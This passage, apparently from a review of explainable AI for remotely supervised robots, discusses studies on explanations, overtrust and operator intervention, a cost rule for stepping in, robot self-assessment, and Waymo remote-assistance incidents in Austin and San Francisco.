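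Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier experiment in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. They gave 30 people a version of Daphne with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person did one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, participants performed better and reported more trust, better situation awareness and more confidence in their answers.

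Daphne's accuracy affected participants' performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust. As with the two rovers at the start of the section, trust seems to rise when the system explains itself and to depend very little on how good the system is. But accuracy varied between groups of only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants were also less confident in their own answers when Daphne was less accurate, so they may have noticed the poor advice without blaming Daphne for it.

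The later experiment, reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), varied how certain the diagnosis was. It compared basic explanations, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, with advanced ones, which gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Each participant used both types, in separate sessions. Participants performed worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, and the advanced explanations improved their performance most in those cases.

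That makes sense, because the reasons for choosing a fault hardly matter when it's the only one that fits the symptoms. When two faults fit almost equally well, a person who sees the reasons for each can check which one matches the readings. But the advanced version added both numbers and justifications, so we can't tell which of them helped. This matters to designers because people with and without a background in AI have placed unwarranted faith in numbers, as an earlier section described.

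A remote robot would also have to detect when it is uncertain. Daphne's advanced explanations could warn people when the choice between two diagnoses was close, but a rover that mistook a shadow for a rock with high confidence would give no such warning.

### The case that explanations cause overtrust

Critics of explainable AI argue that people trust a system more merely because it offers an explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) counts the belief that explanations calibrate trust as one of the field's false assumptions. It cites an experiment in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" rather than judging each one by its content. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The paper also cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations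 were wrong.

If people perform best with the explanations they like least, designers can't choose an explanation based on user preference. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026), Boyer, Robinson and colleagues therefore treat preference as a separate outcome from performance, trust, workload and situation awareness when they compare types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator.

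*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest behavioural evidence for the critics. Its 57 participants had experience of AI but were not necessarily drone operators. They checked 20 alerts from software that looks for cyber-attacks on drones. The researchers chose the alerts so that the software was right about 14 and wrong about six, and participants could not tell which from its stated confidence. A third of the participants had no explanations, a third had a dashboard of charts and figures, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same analyses. Participants recorded a judgement before and after using their interface.

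| Average per participant | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong first judgement when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The third row shows overtrust. People who had correctly disagreed with the software usually gave in after seeing its explanations, and those who used the chat almost always did. Participants gave the two interfaces nearly identical trust ratings, 4.20 and 4.23, so this difference would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone. However, the statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the chat was worse than the dashboard.

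The last row also makes the explanations look more helpful than they were. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, about as often as the chat users were.

Remote operators have another reason to accept an explanation, because checking it can be slow. In the earlier example, a rover reports an obstacle and offers a picture that would take 13 minutes to arrive over a slow link. The operator may have to decide with only the explanation as evidence. Nguyen's participants deferred even though they had the underlying data in front of them.

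### When the explanation includes the robot's limits

Defenders of explanations can point out that, in the same experiment, people without explanations were not well calibrated either. They would have been right more often if they had accepted every verdict, so some of their independence was rejection of good advice.

The averages make it possible to estimate how well each group told good verdicts from bad. Let a be the share of correct verdicts people accepted and b the share of wrong ones. The software was right on 70% of the alerts, so if every final decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict:

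agreement = 0.7a + 0.3b

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

Solving these for each group gives the following estimates, which do not appear in the paper.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Difference | 6 points | 23 points | 13 points |

By these estimates, the dashboard made people much more likely to accept correct verdicts but no more likely to accept wrong ones. Chat made them more likely to accept both, though they could still tell the two apart better than people who had no explanation. The dashboard figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer people kept their correct first judgements, unless the dashboard also led others to reject wrong verdicts they had accepted at first. Either way, the explanations seem to have both helped people tell correct verdicts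 from wrong ones and made them more inclined to agree.

The best argument for explanations is that designers can strengthen the first effect and weaken the second by changing what an explanation contains. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people were better at deciding when to rely on an AI if its explanations showed where and why it might fail, and that general accounts of its reasoning helped less. The review also reports that Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance through "cognitive forcing", which means making people engage with the problem before they decide, for example by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong.

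Suppose the waste-store rover reports that an obstacle blocks the way to Waypoint B. The explanation "I am going to C because the way to B is blocked" encourages the operator to agree, whereas "Two of my three scans show an obstacle, and this sensor has mistaken shiny drums for obstacles before" gives the operator a reason to look at the picture. To make the operator think before agreeing, the interface could show the picture and ask whether it shows an obstacle before revealing the rover's conclusion.

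Forcing takes time, which planners of Mars drives can spare more easily than someone supervising a moving rover. It may also lose its effect if people face it with every routine decision, as may a robot's questions when it doesn't need the answers.

On this evidence, the critics are right that explanations can make people accept bad advice and that higher trust ratings are not a sign of success. But explanations may still improve calibration, since the drone participants seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad even while they deferred more. None of the experiments on forcing or on exposing limits described here involved a remote robot. The argument for using these methods with one is sensible, but it rests on studies in which people judged software's advice on a screen.

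### Learning how far to trust from a few drives

People also learn how reliable a robot is by watching it succeed and fail. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) makes this general point about experience and adds that mutual understanding can turn blind trust into justified trust. Remote operators often gain this experience slowly. Delay can also distort it because, as the previous section showed, people trust a robot less when the link is slow, even if the robot is no worse.

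Suppose a planner knows that a new rover completes either 95% or 60% of its drives, and considers both equally likely. The better rover would complete its first three drives 86% of the time (0.95³) and the worse one 22% of the time (0.6³). After three successes, the chance that the planner has the worse rover is still about one in five. Ten successes in a row would reduce this to about 1%, but that takes ten days at one drive a day, while someone testing the same rover in a yard might see ten drives in a morning.

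Explanations could help operators learn more quickly how much to trust a robot by showing which past drives are relevant to the next one. Suppose a rover has succeeded on 40 of 50 drives. A planner who knows only that total will expect an 80% chance of success on any terrain. If the rover also reports why each drive ended, the planner may discover that it completed 38 of 40 drives over rocky ground but only 2 of 10 over featureless sand, where it loses track of its position. The planner should then expect about a 95% chance of success on rock and 20% on sand.

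If the rover wrongly reports a wheel motor fault as the reason its drives on sand ended, the planner may stop trusting the motor but keep trusting the rover to drive on sand.

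## Do explanations improve decisions to step in?

An operator who knows how often a rover fails on sand still has to decide on each drive whether to stop it. That decision depends only partly on trust. An operator may rightly leave a rover alone despite doubting it, because no command could reach it in time, or may stop a rover they trust because a crash would end the mission.

### A rule for stepping in

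Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the robot fails if the operator leaves it alone.
- a is the chance that a command arrives in time and prevents the failure.
- L is the loss if the robot fails.
- c is the cost of intervening, such as the operator's time and the delay to the task.

If the operator waits, the average loss is pL. If the operator steps in, it is c + p(1 − a)L, because some failures happen anyway. Stepping in is the better choice when:

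p × a × L > c

Suppose a = 0.5, L = 100 and c = 5 (invented numbers), so the decision changes when p passes 0.10. If p is 0.20, the left side is 10 and the operator should step in. The rover then explains that it has slowed down because it is crossing loose gravel, as planned. The operator lowers p to 0.04, which reduces the left side to 2, and should now wait.

The explanation helps only if it is true. If p really is 0.04, waiting instead of stepping in lowers the expected loss from 7 points to 4. If the rover is in fact sinking and p is still 0.20, an operator who waits because of the reassurance raises the expected loss from 15 points to 20.

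Delay affects the decision by lowering a. A command takes effect R + r after the moment it responds to, so a slower link might reduce a from 0.5 to 0.2. The operator should then wait unless p is above 0.25. Operators on slow links therefore have reason to leave the robot alone more often, and to act on earlier signs of trouble when they do step in.

The rule assumes that stepping in can't do harm. If h is the chance that an intervention ruins a drive that would have succeeded, the right side becomes c + (1 − p)hL. With h at 0.1 and p at 0.20, the right side is 13 and the left is still 10, so the operator should wait rather than step in. The space professionals who warned about aborting an operation at the wrong moment were describing cases where h is large.

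### Needed, needless, late and missed

Whether an intervention was a good idea depends partly on what the robot would have done without it.

| | The robot would have failed | The robot would have managed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator steps in, in time | Needed | Needless |
| The operator steps in too late | Late | Needless |
| The operator doesn't step in | Missed, if a command could have prevented the failure | Rightly left alone |

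An intervention that turns out to be needless may still have been a sensible decision. In the illustration, if an operator steps in on 100 drives that each have a 20% chance of failing, 80 of those interventions will be needless, but the total cost will be 1,500, compared with 2,000 for waiting every time.

An explanation can improve on this if it helps the operator tell safe drives from risky ones. Suppose half of the 100 drives have a 4% chance of failing and the other half 36%. An operator who can tell them apart steps in only on the risky half. Needless interventions fall from 80 to 32, about one needed intervention is missed, and the total cost falls to 1,350. An explanation that made every drive sound safer would reduce needless interventions further, but the total cost would rise to 2,000.

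Researchers can count needless interventions only if they know what the robot would have done alone. They can't know this on a real drive, because the operator has changed the outcome, but they can run a simulation with and without the intervention. The table also leaves out mistakes where the operator intervenes in time but tells the robot to do the wrong thing.

### Who steps in early

Experience affects both when operators step in and how well they help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels based on maps from the DARPA underground contest. The participants were staff and doctoral students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and at Monash University. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced.

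The study did not test explanations and had no communication delay. The screen showed the robot's map, planned route, camera video and status, but gave no reasons for its choices. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The robot's movements up to that point were pre-recorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour. Each tunnel had a built-in failure, such as a dead end where the robot got stuck, and the researchers timed interventions from ten seconds after it got stuck.

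Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs such as a halt or a nearby wall, while the others gave the robot longer to recover by itself. One experienced participant later admitted stepping in too soon, saying the robot looked as if it would have returned to the efficient route.

Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and compared the area explored with the area the robot covered alone. Help from intermediate and experienced participants increased the area explored. Help from novices made no significant difference, and some of their waypoints made exploration worse by sending the robot into a narrow tunnel. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the intermediate group's 4.2. Only 19 participants gave a rating.

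In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few people noticed that mistake, and anyone who had stepped in earlier couldn't correct it because they were allowed only one intervention.

These results need some caution because they include only five experienced operators and, judging by the degrees of freedom, the statistical tests treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people. The advantage of waiting may also depend on a fast link. With the 10-second delay and 8-second decision used earlier, an operator who waits until the robot has been stuck for ten seconds gets a command to it 28 seconds after it stopped. That only wastes time if the robot is at a dead end, but it would be far too late for a robot sliding down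 a slope, where the novices' habit might work better.

When asked how help should start, most participants wanted the robot to request it. All but two said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Jiang and colleagues write that novices especially wanted the robot to ask, but the effect of expertise was not significant.

A robot's request for help saves the operator from having to notice trouble, but the robot can ask only if it detects the trouble itself. In the third tunnel it did not ask, because its rules counted what it was doing as normal exploration. An explanation such as "I am taking the long tunnel because it is the widest" might have alerted a supervisor who knew that the robot had been there before. The study does not show whether people would have read such a message in time or acted on it.

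### Helping a robot that has already stopped

Once a robot has stopped and can't continue, p is 1, and the operator mostly needs to know what to do. An explanation can then raise a, the chance that the intervention works.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested this with a simulated robot that was meant to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They recruited 80 people online and dropped ten who made no mistakes in the opening round, assuming those ten weren't novices. The remaining 70 saw six failures without explanation, then 12 more with one of four kinds of explanation or none. For each failure, they named the cause, chose a remedy and were told their score.

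When another object hid the one the robot was looking for, the shortest explanation was that the robot could not find the object. Other versions added the context (the object was hidden from view), the last step the robot had completed (it had finished scanning), or both.

Explanations that included context helped people identify the cause of a failure better than no explanation or a bare report of the failed action. They also helped people choose a remedy better than no explanation did, but the paper reports no significant advantage over the bare report. The result for remedies matters more to an operator, who has to send them.

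Das and colleagues conclude that explanations work best when they include both context and history. The evidence for history is weaker than the evidence for context. They compared people who received no explanation with everyone whose explanation included history, but about half of the second group also received context. Robb and colleagues later tested very similar styles and found that history without context made people more confident but no more accurate.

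The combined version was particularly useful for faults that didn't show in the pictures, such as a controller error. Remote operators face many such faults, since a robot's camera may not show its arm or wheels. The participants in this study had three views of the scene and no delay. Over a slow link, an operator would have to wait another R + r after each wrong remedy before trying again.

In a second study, a neural network generated the explanations. The researchers trained ten versions on kitchen scenes and tested them on office scenes, where the explanations were right 82% of the time on average. The most common confusions included mistaking an object that was too far away for one that was too close to other objects, or the reverse. An operator who moved the robot nearer when someone needed to clear a space would waste the intervention.

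The researchers tested the best version on 41 people and found no significant difference between its explanations and those written by hand. With only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had also chosen this version for its results on the office scenes and then showed people the same scenes, so it may do less well in new settings. Compared with no explanation, its advantage in helping people choose a remedy fell just short of significance (p = 0.060).

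Nobody in these studies had to decide whether to step in. The robot had halted, and waiting was not an option.

### Robots that report their own competence

A robot can also give the operator its own estimate of p, which bears on the decision more directly than most explanations do.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people online guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could drive it themselves, let it drive, or abort the mission. Before some drives, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, this report was based on 100 simulated attempts at the task, while for another it was random, to imitate a robot that judges itself poorly.

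Participants began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, or 3 if they aborted. Aborting always prevented a fall, so a is 1 in the rule from the start of the section, and aborting was better than letting the robot drive when p was above 60%. Participants also lost a tenth of a point for each move they drove by hand, so a crossing of 30 moves lost them 3 points, the same as aborting.

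Teams had significantly fewer failures when the robot gave a real assessment than when it gave none. They also aborted more often, so part of the drop in failures probably came from missions that people gave up on. Conlon and colleagues don't work out which aborted missions would have succeeded, so it's unclear how many of the aborts were needless. They call the effect moderate and report its strength as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test result and the number of tasks imply about 0.15.

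The researchers measured who was in control by subtracting the person's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. A drive with 15 moves by the robot and five by the person scores 0.5. People drove more themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence, and left more to it when the report was fair or better, whether the report was real or random. People therefore relied on the reported confidence, which helped only because it was usually right. Their trust ratings barely changed, although their behaviour changed a good deal.

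Some of the real reports may have misled people too. One version of the robot made random moves half the time, but the simulations, as the paper describes them, assumed normal driving. If so, that version would have reported more confidence than its driving justified.

According to Jiang and colleagues, another experiment by the same team, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), found that novices ignored the robot's stated confidence, which caused problems with trust and performance. The robot had judged only its own abilities. A robot's low confidence is a good reason to take over only if the operator can do better, and a novice may not be able to.

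### Updating the report during a drive

A robot's assessment made before departure can go out of date, for example if a rock falls across the route, but repeating the full assessment continuously would use too much computing power. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) has the robot run a quick check at every step and repeat the full assessment only when something unexpected happens.

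1. The robot predicts where it should be at each moment, with a probability for each possible position.
2. It compares its measured position with the prediction. The score is the total probability of all positions even less likely than the measured one, so a score near 0 means a surprise.
3. If the score falls below a limit, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present position and reports its new confidence.

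The quick check took 0.003 seconds in simulation, and the full assessment took about 46 seconds. A higher limit triggers more assessments, which makes the reports more accurate but takes up more mission time.

In ten demonstrations with a real robot, a cardboard box appeared on its route. A printed marker on the box helped the robot recognise it. The robot stopped, reassessed the task and reported very bad confidence. The supervisor drove it around the box, and after another assessment the robot reported very good confidence and finished the journey alone. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the method runs on a real machine, but not how other operators would use it.

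On a slow link, the 46 seconds add to the delay just as the signal's travel time does. With the earlier figures, a command would take effect 64 seconds after the surprise, and a rover that kept moving at 0.5 metres per second would have travelled 32 metres by then. It would have to stop while it reassessed, as the robot in the demonstration did. A short first message, such as "something unexpected, stopping to check", would at least let the operator start looking at the pictures.

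The confidence label also differs from p. The robot compares the simulated runs that meet a target with those that miss it, weighting each run by how far it beats or misses the target. Suppose a robot has to arrive within 100 seconds, and 80 runs out of 100 finish 10 seconds early while the other 20 finish 40 seconds late. The two weighted totals are about equal, so confidence is only "fair", even though the robot would arrive on time four times out of five.

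This example assumes that the score is the good side's share of the total. The formula printed in the paper can't produce a score below 0.5. But the robot reported "very bad" confidence, which requires a score below 0.25, so the software presumably used something closer to the version assumed here. Both versions combine how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. An operator who reads "fair" as a 50% chance of failure and then multiplies that by the loss therefore counts the size of the failure twice.

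### Sharing decisions with a firefighting robot

In the experiments so far, either the person or the robot was driving at any one time. Firefighting robots also raise the problem of who should make decisions that affect people's lives. Verhagen studied this in simulations, using a method he developed with experts to evaluate "meaningful human control". Part of meaningful human control is that people should be able to trace what a robot does back to human reasons and responsibility.

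His findings suggest that people would rather be more involved in such decisions than give the robot more autonomy. People also took on more moral responsibility when the robot explained the possible consequences. For example, if a robot says only that it wants to search the east wing first, the operator can approve almost without thinking. If it adds that the people in the west wing will have to wait ten minutes longer, the operator is also deciding whether those people should wait.

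Feeling more responsible may be good in itself, but it isn't evidence that people chose better. Someone who feels responsible might step in more often than the rule would justify, because harm from intervening can seem easier to defend than harm from doing nothing. Involving a person also takes time, and in a fire the loss may grow with every minute.

Verhagen also built TEAMS, a system that lets a firefighting robot propose where to drive next, explain the proposal, and then drive there by itself. It is meant for smoke, where an operator who steers by camera can see very little. The operator can also object before the robot sets off, when a correction is easy and can't arrive too late. Planners of Mars drives use explanations of a schedule in the same way, but over a day instead of minutes. According to the thesis, TEAMS needs better software and its users need more training. The findings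 don't establish that explained proposals lead firefighters to better interventions.

### What the remote staff of driverless cars see

The largest service in which people step in remotely is Waymo's driverless taxi service. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) states that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 taxis, or about one for every 43 cars. The staff don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a question when its software needs more information, and it can accept or reject the answer.

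According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), staff see live video from the car's outside cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected around the car. At a building site with an odd arrangement of cones, the car might ask which lane the cones are meant to close. Staff can answer, tell the car to use a certain lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and according to Waymo, it solves the vast majority of such situations without help.

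Much of this is transparency, and the car's question also shows what it needs from the staff. The company's description doesn't mention staff being told why the software is unsure, what it would do without an answer, or how confident it is.

Waymo reports short delays on the link, with a median of 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad, or 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for a round trip. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the staff work in the Philippines, that delays differ between companies, and that each company decides for itself how much delay is safe. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a special team based in the United States can move a stopped car.

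Remote staff can't prevent a sudden collision. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car in Santa Monica that braked from 17 miles per hour but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers 7.6 metres every second, so a remote assistant would have had almost no chance of preventing the collision even if somebody had been watching.

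### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed the bus, a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB reports that six vehicles passed the bus in all and that there was no crash.

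The car's caution was justified, and the intervention caused the mistake. In the rule, h is the chance of this kind of mistake, where stepping in ruins something that would have gone well. The car had already stopped, so an unsure assistant could have left it there with only a short delay.

The case also weakens the argument that remote assistance is safe because the car can reject advice. Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies that answered an inquiry into remote assistance claimed their software would ignore dangerous advice, but it says the Austin case casts doubt on this. If the software requests help because it can't detect whether the signals are on, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

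The prompt requested only a fact, and it might have helped to add what the car would do with the answer. For example, "If you answer No, I will drive past the bus" would have shown the assistant the consequence of that answer, much as the firefighting robot's explanations did. Nobody has reported testing such prompts with remote staff, and no wording would help an assistant who couldn't make out the signals in the video.

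### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Mijares Torres's *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

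Time spent waiting in a queue adds to R + r. If each question takes a minute, 70 staff are free and 500 cars ask at once, the last car waits about seven minutes before anyone looks at its question, compared with half a second for the signal. These figures are an illustration, since Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or how long each one took.

A queue also increases c. A needless question normally takes a few seconds of somebody's time, but when staff are overloaded it also delays every car behind it in the queue, including any that can't move without help. This is a practical objection to robots that ask questions only to keep people alert. An explanation could help staff choose which car to answer first if it showed whether each car was blocking a junction or had stopped in a safe place.

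Which car staff should help first can also depend on the other cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to release them in a particular order. A car that explains only its own situation doesn't give staff enough information to work out that order. It may report that a vehicle is in the way without identifying it as another taxi waiting for an answer from the same office.

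Waymo's remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to staff. Waymo says the requests dated from its early, cautious period, and that it was giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent another backlog, but it also removes a human check from each crossing. Whether that is wise depends on how often staff had correctly answered "don't go".

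### What the companies haven't said

Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat 70 people oversee its 3000 vehicle fleet* says that the company had kept the frequency of requests confidential, and that the number of staff is only a clue to it. If each request takes one minute, 70 people can answer at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. If each takes five minutes, the limit is about one request per car every three and a half hours. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent the inquiry's questions, which included how often people intervene.

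The frequency alone wouldn't show whether staff make good decisions. Waymo's three accounts of remote assistance omit how often the answers are wrong, how often the cars reject them, and how long staff take to reply. They also include no comparison of different ways to word a question, although Waymo could run one more easily than a laboratory because its staff answer questions all day. Koopman, a critic of the industry, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many answers prevented a failure, how many were unnecessary, and how many, like the one in Austin, led the car to make a mistake.
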